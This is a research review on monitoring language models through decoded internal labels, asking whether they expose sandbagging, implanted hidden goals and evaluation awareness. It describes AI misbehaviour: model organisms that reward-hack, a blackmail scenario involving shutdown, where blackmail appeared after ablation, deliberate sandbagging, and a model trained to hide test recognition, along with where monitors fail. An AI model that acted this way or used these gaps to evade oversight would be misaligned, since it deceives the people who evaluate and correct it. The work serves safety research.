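When a behaviour is rare, as in the earlier example of a million transcripts, false alarms can outnumber true ones even if the label does well on coverage and specificity. For example, if a model sandbags in 20 of 10,000 episodes, and the label appears in 80% of the sandbagged episodes and 1% of the honest ones, it flags 16 sandbagged episodes and about 100 honest ones.

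| | 1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagged episodes caught | 16 | 16 |
| Sandbagged episodes missed | 4 | 4 |
| Honest episodes flagged | about 100 | about 1 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 14% | about 94% |

In general, if b is the share of episodes with sandbagging, c is the coverage and f is the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

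Here b is 0.002, so even a small f adds a lot to the denominator. This problem is hard to see from overall accuracy. With a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor classifies 99.0% of episodes correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.8% correctly.

Laboratory tests can also hide how many of a label's alarms would be false when sandbagging is rare. If researchers tested the same label on 5,000 sandbagged and 5,000 honest episodes, they would get 4,000 true alarms and 50 false ones, so almost 99% of the alarms would be right. Coverage and specificity would be the same as before, and only the share of sandbagged episodes would have changed.

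Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but usually also lowers coverage. If reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% meant catching only 40% of the sandbagged episodes, about eight of every nine alarms would be right, but the monitor would miss 12 of the 20 cases. A rate that low is also hard to demonstrate. If n independent honest episodes produce no false alarms, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 honest episodes with no false alarms, including role-play and fiction in which words such as "fake" have innocent uses.

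## Whether label and behaviour can come apart in ordinary tasks

Labels are easier to test on simple facts about text, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or how many characters a line has, than on sandbagging, because nobody can yet say with confidence when a deployed model is sandbagging. Gurnee and colleagues ran several experiments on such facts, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their results let us check coverage, specificity and causal dependence where the truth is known. They found a label that the model did not always use, processes that had no label, and a label for something that wasn't there.

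### "Spanish" and the Spanish passage

The researchers wrote eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave the model four kinds of task on each passage: name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changes language partway through. In each case they also swapped the word direction for the passage's language with the one for another language. These are the results for a Spanish passage when they swapped "Spanish" and "French".

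| Request | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (It contains one French sentence.) | Yes | Yes |

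On nearly every trial across the eight passages, the swap changed the language the model named and the answers that depended on it. It had little effect on the model's continuations or on its detection of a language switch. Yet the name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks.

The label therefore has good coverage here, but whether the behaviour depends on it varies with the task. A monitor that detected "Spanish" while the model continued the passage would have identified the language correctly, but the label would not be the reason the model was writing Spanish. When the researchers replaced the label with a false one, the output stayed the same.

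The two negative results have weaknesses. The researchers describe the swap as covering the tokens of the question, so the passage's tokens may have kept the label "Spanish", and the model could have used those tokens when it continued the text. The test with the French sentence is even harder to interpret, because the swap exchanges "Spanish" and "French". If the swap also reached the French sentence, that sentence would be labelled "Spanish" in a passage labelled "French", and "yes" would still be the right answer.

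It makes sense that writing Spanish would not depend on the model's internal label for the language. Every word of the passage is evidence about what kind of word should come next, so the model can continue the passage without first representing the language as a single concept. Naming an author is different because the model has to get from the language to a fact that isn't in the passage.

### Line breaks without numbers

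When a text has lines of roughly equal width, a model continuing it must keep track of the line length to start each new line at about the right point. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model represents this length as a number in the J-space. They used 11 passages and three requests, and in each case replaced any number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. One passage gave these results.

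| Request | Numbers in the readout | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks at about the right column | No change |
| Give the line length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial, so it had information about the length each time. That information appeared as numbers only when the question required it. Numbers were most common when the model had to work out the first letter, even though its answer never contained a number. This suggests that numbers appear because the model uses them in another step, not simply because it is about to output them.

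A monitor looking for a count would have missed the process that placed the line breaks. But the test counted only numbers as successes, so a narrower or different label, such as "wrapping", could have been in the readout without being counted. Shanks and St. John's Information Criterion is meant to prevent this mistake. The model may also store the length in a form that doesn't match any number word. In either case, a supervisor who didn't know what else to look for would miss the process.

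The experiment also shows why it is risky to check a label by asking the model about it. Asking for the line length made "46" appear in the readout, so a researcher who looked only after asking could wrongly conclude that it had been there before the question.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can follow grammar and style when the words for them are rare or absent in the readout. When they asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, the model answered "unacceptable", but no word for adjectives appeared in the readout. When they asked which part of speech should come next, words for adjectives appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect rarely or never appeared in the readout until they asked for it.

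Many of the processes without labels may be too minor for a supervisor to care about. The researchers examined what lies outside the J-space using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal states down into recurring components. At any layer, no more than about 15% of the components met their criterion for being in the J-space, excluding those that mainly produce the next word. The components outside it mostly dealt with syntax and bookkeeping. One responded to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and another to the variable in a loop that counts down. This makes the gap in coverage less worrying, but the researchers point out that a misaligned behaviour could also bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it enough.

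### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

A label can also appear when the thing it names is absent. In another experiment, the researchers showed the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. At the code's tokens, they measured how strongly the J-lens showed words such as "python" and also applied a probe for real Python code. The probe was based on the average difference between the model's states on Python code and on other code. They removed the part of the probe that lay in the J-space, so the word "python" could not directly affect it.

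They did the same with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples of each. For instance, they told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, then compared the result with an actual past-tense sentence.

| What the model read | Name of the property in the readout | Probe for the property |
|---|---|---|
| Text without the property, with an instruction to imagine it | Typically rose by several standard deviations | Stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline |
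| Text that really had the property | Rose in some categories but not others | Rose by three to six standard deviations |

A standard deviation here measures how much the readings normally vary, so a change of one is unremarkable and a change of six is very large. The instruction put "python" into the readout but left the rest of the model's representation of the code almost unchanged, so anyone relying on the labels would have identified Python that was only imaginary. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but they would have missed it because "past" remained far down the list of decoded words.

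The label "python" is false as a description of the code, but it could accurately describe what the model is imagining. A ranked list of words doesn't show which of these the label describes. The instruction also contains the word "Python", so some of the effect may just be repetition. A prompt might mislead a monitor in the same way, by putting a word such as "testing" into the readout when the model isn't testing anything.

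The probe failed to move partly because the researchers had removed the part of it that the instruction was most likely to affect. But real Python code did move what was left, so the probe could have detected a wider change. A more important limitation is that the experiment compared two internal measurements and did not test what the model would do next. If asked to run the code, the model might have used the label "python" and followed Python's rules.

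Another problem with using a probe as the standard of truth is that it can detect information the model isn't using. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied this in Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. They gave it prompts containing a falsehood and collected 25 cases in which the model repeated the falsehood although the correct answer appeared in its J-lens readout. A probe trained on 640 other prompts distinguished truth from falsehood with 77% accuracy, but ablating the probe's direction restored no correct answers. Ablating the J-lens direction for the false word restored 11 of the 25, while ablating a random direction restored none.

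Davide and Collovà conclude that decoding something from a model's state doesn't prove that it controls the output. They are right, but their comparison of the two methods is unfair. Deleting information about what is true is an odd way to make a model more truthful, while deleting the direction for a false word makes the model less likely to say that word and more likely to say another. For the tense probe in Claude, the better evidence is that the model chose next words that fitted the tense of the passage, so it must have been using information about tense in some form.

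### The name of a task and the state that runs it

A task label has to name an activity, but "Spanish", "46", "python" and "past" all describe a piece of text. It would therefore help to know what kind of internal state makes a model carry out one activity rather than another. Research on how models learn from examples partly answers this question.

Suppose a prompt reads "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →". A language model will usually continue with "light", although nobody has told it to give opposites. It has worked out the task from the examples, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. In 2023, Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a single internal state can carry much of what the model has worked out. They called this state a task vector. It can be extracted and transplanted in three steps:

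1. Run the model on a prompt with several examples and record its internal state at the last arrow, at a chosen layer.
2. Give the model a new prompt with no examples, such as "big →".
3. Replace the state at the new arrow with the recorded one, and let the model finish.

The model then tends to answer "small". *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a common variation, in which researchers average the states at the arrows over many prompts for the same task. This removes most of what is specific to words such as "hot" and "day" and leaves what the prompts share. Todd and colleagues independently found something similar, also in 2023, and called it a function vector. A few attention heads carry it from the examples to the place where the model uses it.

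Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested transplanted task vectors on 33 simple tasks with Llama-13B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model answered correctly about 10% of the time without examples and 72% of the time with a transplanted task vector. The 72% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers reported the layer that worked best.

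Dong and colleagues describe another, more demanding test by Hendel and his co-authors, who took the vector for one task and put it into a prompt whose examples demonstrated a different task. The model mostly did the task that the vector came from. Changing an internal state therefore changed the task itself, whereas the swap of "repeat" and "switch" changed a choice within a task.

Task vectors often don't decode to the names of their tasks, which makes them less useful as task labels. When researchers pass a task vector through the model's final output layer, the top words tend to be possible answers, so a vector for finding capital cities would give the names of cities rather than "capital". The 2023 studies first reported this, and it was especially clear in GPT-J, an older model.

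Dong and colleagues offer an explanation. They propose that a task vector is a weighted blend of the examples, which works like one typical example when someone transplants it. In their simplified model, each state has one half for inputs and one half for outputs. If the examples have inputs x₁, x₂, … and outputs y₁, y₂, …, the task vector is

z = (α₁ Σ βᵢxᵢ, α₂ Σ βᵢyᵢ)

where the βs are the weights given to each example and the αs are constants. The output layer reads only the second half, which is a blend of the ys. With the examples above, that would be a mixture of "cold", "down" and "night". The word "opposite" isn't part of the blend, so there is no reason for it to appear. A supervisor would see some likely answers and have to guess the task that connects them.

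This account also predicts when task vectors will fail. If the vector works like a single example, the model can only infer a very simple rule from it, one that turns every input into a multiple of the same blended output. Suppose a two-way task must turn x into y and also y into x. Both would then have to be multiples of the same vector, so y = cx and x = cy for some number c. It follows that c² = 1, so y must equal x or −x. Copying a word fits the first case, and the researchers suggest that opposites fit the second. Other two-way tasks should fail, and the results of the researchers' tests on the smaller Llama-7B mostly matched this prediction.

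| Task | Accuracy with ten examples in the prompt | Accuracy with a transplanted task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Change lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Change either case to the other | 100% | 55% |
| Change "go" to "going" | 99% | 95% |
| Change either form to the other | 80% | 41% |
| Give the opposite | 83% | 73% |
| Copy a letter | 100% | 98% |

On the two-way case task, the model usually produced the correct letter when given the vector, but in a random case. It did the task perfectly when the examples were in its prompt, so it must have been using something that the vector at the last arrow didn't contain. Even a state that can change which task the model does may therefore be only part of what it uses to do the task.

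The missing task names may be present but undetected. Decoding with the output layer alone is the logit lens method, which often misreads middle layers, and the J-lens might find a name that the logit lens misses. The name could also be at a different layer or token. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the state which runs a task will decode to a description of it. A supervisor could instead collect task vectors for known activities and check which of them a model's current state most resembles, without decoding either into words. This would only work for activities whose vectors the supervisor had collected, and someone would have to show that it works for long tasks as well as one-word answers.

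### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A model's description of its own method can also be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at the same time. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

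Gurnee and colleagues later used the J-lens to examine individual components from this line of research. One component, which becomes active when a sum ends in 95, responds to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. It pushes the model towards numbers that meet both conditions, a process that doesn't resemble carrying a 1.

This is a clear case of the failure that Nisbett and Wilson described. The model gave a standard explanation of addition, which anyone could have given without seeing how the model reached its answer. But it gave this explanation afterwards, when asked about its method, so the explanation is weaker evidence about labels decoded during the task. "Adding" would be a correct label whichever method the model used. The account would be false only at a finer level of detail, where the label might be "carrying".

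In a longer calculation, Sonnet 4.5 seems to label one step but not another. When it calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the first addition appears to happen outside the J-space, because swapping out 4 or 17 there has almost no effect on the answer. For the multiplication, the readout contains the word "doubled", and replacing it with "tripled" changes the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. This is a single example, and most of the influence on the answer still came from parts of the model's state that the J-lens couldn't name.

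### How the three views explain the results

A sceptic about labels could cite "python" and the model's account of carrying the 1. Both fit what anyone would expect from the prompt, but other evidence suggests that the model's state or method was different. "Spanish" is harder for a sceptic to explain, because the passage never names its language and replacing the label changes which author the model chooses. The label is therefore more than a plausible story the model could tell about itself. The sceptic could still reply that any reader would recognise the passage as Spanish, and that the label is the result of a process rather than a description of it.

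The missing numbers fit the conditional view. Ericsson and Simon expected people to lose access to the steps of a well-practised skill, but to be able to report what they attend to. A model has had a lot of practice at breaking lines, and a question about their length seems to do what attention does in a person. The continuation task fits the view less well, because the readout contained "Spanish" although the model apparently didn't need it. Ericsson and Simon would have to say that the model was attending to the language unnecessarily, which is possible but hard to check.

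Gurnee and colleagues predicted most of this pattern from the workspace view. In their account, a concept has to enter the J-space when the model needs to report it or use it in a new way, but routine processing can happen without the J-space. Their wider ablations, which damaged translation but not multiple-choice answering, also fit this account. However, it is hard to decide beforehand what counts as routine. They suggest defining a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space is true by definition. Smith and Miller made the same complaint about Nisbett and Wilson's use of "process". A supervisor needs a definition that doesn't refer to the J-space to know in advance which behaviours the labels will miss.

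## Whether labels reveal hidden goals

A label such as "writing a recipe" can be accurate and still leave out a hidden goal. To find out whether labels ever name the hidden goal, researchers use model organisms, which are models in which they have deliberately implanted a goal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports tests on two model organisms. In both, the J-lens showed words related to the implanted behaviour on prompts that gave no hint of it, but it is harder to establish that these words named a goal the model was pursuing at the time.

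### "Reward" and "bias" on unrelated questions

The first organism, from Marks and colleagues, adds chocolate to recipes to score well with reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this goal. Its early training text included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them. Some of the biases are harmless, like the one for chocolate, but another is against advising people to see a doctor.

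Gurnee and colleagues gave the model organism neutral prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that touched on one of the biases (a request for a banana bread recipe) and prompts about the model itself ("Tell me about yourself"). At the start of each reply, they checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words in the middle layers. Both words appeared consistently on all three kinds of prompt, most often when a bias was relevant. Neither appeared in a control model trained without the goal. When they used the logit lens instead, they found neither word in the model organism.

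On these prompts, the label separates the two models perfectly. A label that is always present would help an auditor decide whether to release the model. But the label is much less useful for judging a single reply, because it appears even when the implanted biases are irrelevant, as with 17 times 23. A monitor using it to decide which replies to block would flag nearly all of them.

The organism learned about the biases and learned to exploit them, but the control model did neither. "Reward" and "bias" might therefore reflect the organism's knowledge of the biases, its goal of exploiting them, or both. Testing a model that was trained on the documents but not trained to exploit the biases would help separate these explanations.

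### Learning about cheating before learning to cheat

The second organism provides roughly that comparison for a different behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model to "reward hack", or exploit flaws in how a coding task is scored instead of doing the task properly. This also led the model to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. Gurnee and colleagues examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from this line of research.

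The researchers used 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted how often "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly", "hidden" and their variants were among the top ten words at that point.

| Checkpoint | Training | Deception words at "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary supervised training | Essentially none |
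| Documents | Synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks | Already substantial |
| Coding practice | Reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the model learned to cheat | Higher still |
| Safety training | Further training that removed the misbehaviour from chat but not from longer coding work | Partly reduced |

One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers, with no test to cheat on. The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt". In the other three checkpoints, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" dominated.

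The second row of the table complicates the claim that labels reveal hidden goals, because the words appeared before the model had practised cheating. The J-lens shows what a model is disposed to say, and documents about cheating on code teach a model to associate "fake" and "trick" with coding. A coding request could then make these words more likely to appear, much as someone who has just read a book about fraud might think of fraud while filling in a tax return. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the signal is strongest at "I" because the disposition is tied to the model's identity. But a model would also begin to describe itself at "I", so the signal there may simply reflect what the documents taught it about AI systems.

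If the label is meant to detect learned cheating, it isn't specific enough, because a monitor would have flagged a model that had only read about cheating. The document checkpoint might already have had some inclination to cheat, but the readout can't show whether it did. None of the checkpoints showed the signal on prompts unrelated to coding. This is consistent with both the organism's misbehaviour, which is specific to coding, and the documents, which were also about coding.

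The signal's strength is more informative than its presence. It rose when the model learned to cheat and fell when safety training partly corrected this behavior. A developer who tracked the same words throughout training might notice such a rise, but only if they had chosen the right words.

### How training method affects legibility

Both model organisms learned from synthetic documents that explicitly described the behaviour, and real hidden goals may not arise this way. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI agent investigate them. Models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. More effective training not to confess made audits harder still.

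Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied the effect of training method more directly. They trained 61 small model organisms with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried four ways of reading the quirk from internal states, including the J-lens. The quirks still varied widely in how easy they were to read. No training method consistently made them easiest to read, and the rankings changed with the quirk, the reading technique and the underlying model.

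The most realistic of the seven methods, which worked the quirk into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, often produced the least legible models. The researchers also distilled 96 further models, training them on the outputs of the first set or of models simply instructed to show the quirk. An investigator using an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The J-lens showed a similar trend, although the researchers tried it on only some of the distilled models.

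Even these tests were easier for the J-lens than a real audit might be. Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the difference between an organism's states and those of the model it came from, but a real auditor may not have that original model. They also scored the decoded words for relevance to the known quirk, so nobody had to identify the quirk from the words alone.

Artificial training may not always make a behaviour easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 organisms from the *Lottery* project and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general abilities. The lens's performance had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. Crude training can damage a model enough to make its readout unintelligible, so some organisms may make a reading method look worse than it is. All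 these models had only one or two billion parameters, and none of the quirks in this comparison required a plan. Still, the findings are enough reason to treat the two J-lens successes as proof that a trained-in theme can be readable, but not as evidence of how often a real hidden goal would be.

### Auditors who do not know the goal

Gurnee and colleagues knew what their model organisms had learned when they chose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge might ignore "reward" and "bias" in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot".

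Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage. They gave the reward-model organism to an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the research that introduced the organism. The auditor could question the organism and use other tools, including natural language autoencoders, which describe internal states in sentences. It then wrote a report on the root cause of the odd behaviour. An audit counted as a win only if the report established that the organism knew its habits matched documented biases of reward models; noticing the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the auditor's win rates without access to training data.

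| What the auditor could search | Result |
|---|---|
| No training data | Won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder, and under 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools |
| All the training data | Won more often with the autoencoder than without it |
| Only the early training text, which included the invented study | Did well by searching, with no benefit from the autoencoder |

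In a typical success without training data, the auditor got the organism to show one of its habits, read the descriptions across the reply, and found that they described the habit as a known bias of reward models. This is better evidence than a count of preselected words because nobody had told the auditor what to look for. The autoencoder's training data didn't include the invented study either.

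A success rate of 12% to 15% is still low. If audits were independent, ten of them would produce at least one correct report 72% to 80% of the time. But in a real audit, someone would then have to identify the correct report without already knowing the hidden goal.

The choice of layer also made the task easier than a real audit. The researchers read the states just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already located a representation of reward-model bias. When they trained the autoencoder on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar problem in six models trained to keep a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word more reliably when the autoencoder read an earlier layer than the one it was trained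 on. Giving the autoencoder many layers at once helped, and would mean an auditor didn't have to guess the right one.

The verbalizer began as a copy of the organism, so its own weights contained some knowledge of the invented study. When it mentions reward-model bias, that information may come from the organism's internal state or from the verbalizer's own weights. The source may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the organism has learned, but it matters a great deal for monitoring, because a description drawn from the verbalizer's weights wouldn't show that the goal was active at that moment.

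Auditors will also have to distinguish between similar goals, such as pleasing reward models and pleasing users. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a simpler version of this. An AI judge had to pick out the true account of a conversation from fluent alternatives with one or two false details. Scores were scaled so that 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect. The judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another when it read autoencoder descriptions, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation. The descriptions conveyed the general subject well but were poor at ruling out accounts that were almost correct.

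Anthropic's auditors nonetheless use these descriptions on production models. Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the auditors found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. Auditors can then investigate such cases by other means, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the method.

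### Testing whether a goal is in force

Neither J-lens test on the model organisms checked whether their behavior causally depended on the labels. The obvious test would be to remove "reward" and "bias" from the internal states of the model that adds chocolate to recipes and see whether it still puts chocolate in banana bread.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar on Claude Opus 4.6, with a goal supplied by the prompt. They asked for a random odd number, but a system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the autoencoder's descriptions did. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. They turned the original and edited descriptions back into internal states and added the difference between the two to the model's state at one token. The model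 then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.

This suggests the description captured a belief the model was using. But small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A goal written into a prompt may also work differently from one learned over months of training.

When Gurnee and colleagues gave an auditing agent the J-lens for the same conversation, the agent saw the words "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". It scored 4.5 out of 10 on claims about what the model was thinking, while an agent with autoencoder descriptions scored 10. The comparison favours the autoencoder because its findings defined the right answers, but it still shows how hard it can be to infer a goal from a few disconnected words.

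### The blackmail test

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model finds in a company's email that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues read Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal states as it processed the messages, before it had written anything.

| What the model was reading | Words in the J-lens readout |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (for "blackmail"), "compromise", "scandal" |
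| The plan to shut it down | "threat", "survival", "self", "preservation" |
| The last position before its reply | "leverage", "threatening", "murder", "solution" |

Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, though these words make it look as if it was moving towards it. They may show that the model was considering coercion, as the researchers believe, or only that it was following a story in which anyone would see the opportunity. A monitor that treated "leverage" as a sign of intent would have raised a false alarm.

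"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early on. To check whether suspicion of a test was influencing the model, the researchers removed 28 word directions from its middle layers, including those for "scenario", "simulation", "benchmark" and several word fragments. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each, with and without this change.

| | Unaltered model | After the ablation |
|---|---|---|
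| Model states that the situation is a test | 71% of runs | 3% of runs |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

The fall in stated awareness is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the "scenario" and "simulation" directions should make the model less likely to say that it is in one. The blackmail is stronger evidence, because none of the 28 directions stands for blackmail or ethics. When the model resorted to blackmail, its written reasoning treated the shutdown as real. In most of the other runs, it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

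The comparison was with an unaltered model, so it doesn't rule out that removing any 28 directions would have weakened the model's judgement. Repeating the test with unrelated words would help check this. Another experiment makes general damage a less likely explanation for the change in awareness. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a single component whose J-lens words included "fake" and "suspicious". When they suppressed it, the model called the situation a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50.

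This is the best evidence here that a decoded label affects how a model behaves, although the label names a belief about the situation rather than a goal. Such a label could still help an auditor looking for hidden goals. If "fake" ranks high throughout a safety test, good behaviour in that test is weaker evidence about what the model would do elsewhere.

### Measuring suspicion of a test

Auditors who use the label in this way need to know how reliably it tracks a model's suspicions. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple score from the strength of "fictional" and "simulation" relative to 100 unrelated words. They compared it with autoencoder descriptions of Opus 4.6's states during audits. A state that the autoencoder method flagged as suspicious scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the average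 score on all 11 sets of tests. But on six of 16 evaluations, the score was no higher than in ordinary conversations with Claude.

Agreement between two reading methods doesn't show that either is right, and the autoencoder method has at least one known gap. On the blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than Opus 4.6 stated it outright, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention the suspicion.

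Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a model whose recognition of tests is easier to check. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from a standard knowledge exam. This dropped to 0.1% when they told the model in a prompt that it was not being evaluated.

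The researchers then tried to predict whether a reply would contain the symbol, using J-lens readouts taken just before the model began to reason. The figures below give the chance that a reply with the symbol scored higher than one without it.

| Prompts | Gurnee and colleagues' words | Longer word list |
|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 68% | 82% |
| Reasoning problems | 54% | 78% |
| EvalAwareBench, a test-awareness benchmark | 52% | 66% |
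| Triggers, another test-awareness set | 45% | 52% |
| Median | 53% | 72% |

With the original words, the J-lens was barely better than guessing. The longer word list did better, but it was the best of 22 ways of scoring the readout, at the best of 11 positions. Both were chosen using these same results, so it would probably do worse on new prompts. Probes and activation oracles were no more reliable.

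The original words may have failed because they describe the wrong kind of suspicion. Donnelly and colleagues found that their model responded to the format of exam questions and largely ignored signs that someone was testing its intentions. "Fictional" and "simulation" suit a staged story about an affair, but a model that recognises a multiple-choice exam has no reason to think of it as fiction. Shanks and St. John warn against this mismatch in their Information Criterion. The problem is worse for an auditor looking for an unknown goal, who can't easily tell which words would reveal it.

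## Whether labels reveal sandbagging and substituted tasks

A model pursuing a hidden goal can still do its assigned task, just as a banana bread recipe with added chocolate is still a banana bread recipe. But a model that sandbags or substitutes a task does something other than what it was instructed to do. An accurate label should therefore differ from the instructions, so the supervisor has a definite reference to check the label against.

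Suppose a test asks a model a hard multiple-choice chemistry question. The model works out that the answer is C but deliberately answers B to hide that it knows. Its task label would conflict with the instructions only if the label were as detailed as "answering wrongly".

If the sceptics are right, the readout will contain words like "chemistry" and "answer", just as it would for an honest model. On Ericsson and Simon's account, the readout depends on how the model came to fail. A model that weighs up each question has to keep track of the right answer, C, and its plan to avoid giving it, so "C" and perhaps "wrong" should appear. A model with long practice at failing might show neither. The workspace view also predicts "C", and implies that removing it should change the answer. Claude had trouble avoiding "France" once researchers removed the word from its workspace, so a sandbagger without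 "C" might answer C by mistake. But Claude could still answer multiple-choice questions after heavy ablation of the J-space, so a model may also be able to fail them without it.

An honest model that doesn't know the chemistry might also answer B. Detecting sandbagging requires telling these two models apart, which monitors can fail to do. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a study of sandbagging detection, found that a second model acting as a monitor tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion.

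### Prompted sandbagging

Nobody seems to have published a test of the J-lens or natural language autoencoders on a model known to be sandbagging. The closest evidence comes from other methods of reading internal states, and its value depends on why the model underperforms. Researchers can prompt a model to do badly or train it to do badly under certain conditions. A model might also sandbag spontaneously because it has concluded that a low score would serve some aim.

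The closest thing to a decoded label is an activation oracle's answer to a question about a model's internal states. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal et al., 2026) cites a study in which Agarwal and Agarwal found that activation oracles detected prompted sandbagging but not sandbagging from fine-tuning. They found a weak signal in the fine-tuned model, but couldn't tell whether it came from the sandbagging or from the fine-tuning itself, because they had no honest model with similar training to compare it with.

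Even the success with prompted sandbagging may not show that oracles can detect sandbagging. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, oracles can answer by paraphrasing text close to the state they are reading. If the prompt tells a model to answer wrongly, an oracle that recovers the prompt will report sandbagging whether or not the model is doing it. Researchers could test for this by giving the same instruction to a model that ignores it and seeing whether the oracle still reports sandbagging.

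AISI researchers studied prompted sandbagging to answer the narrow question of whether deliberate sandbagging is easy to detect once a model is doing it. In *white box control at uk aisi update on sandbagging*, they report that telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate a very weak model was a highly effective way to make it underperform. The label for this model might well be "imitating" or "beginner", which a search for words like "sandbagging" would miss.

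Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried to undo prompted sandbagging from the inside. They used the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The model normally got 58.6% right, and 15.6% when the prompt told it to sandbag. They had already built a probe that could distinguish test prompts from ordinary use, and it classified 94% of the prompts in a separate sandbagging dataset as tests. They then tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's internal state as it answers. Some directions came from probes and others from the components of a sparse autoencoder, known as features. They measured what share of the lost accuracy each method recovered:

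recovery = (accuracy after the change − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

| Change | Recovery | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with probes for test awareness | Under 5% | Under 18% |
| Steering with the most effective feature | 25% | About 26% |
| Steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons | About 22% | About 25% |
| Adding a suffix to the prompt that suggested real deployment | 83% | About 51% |

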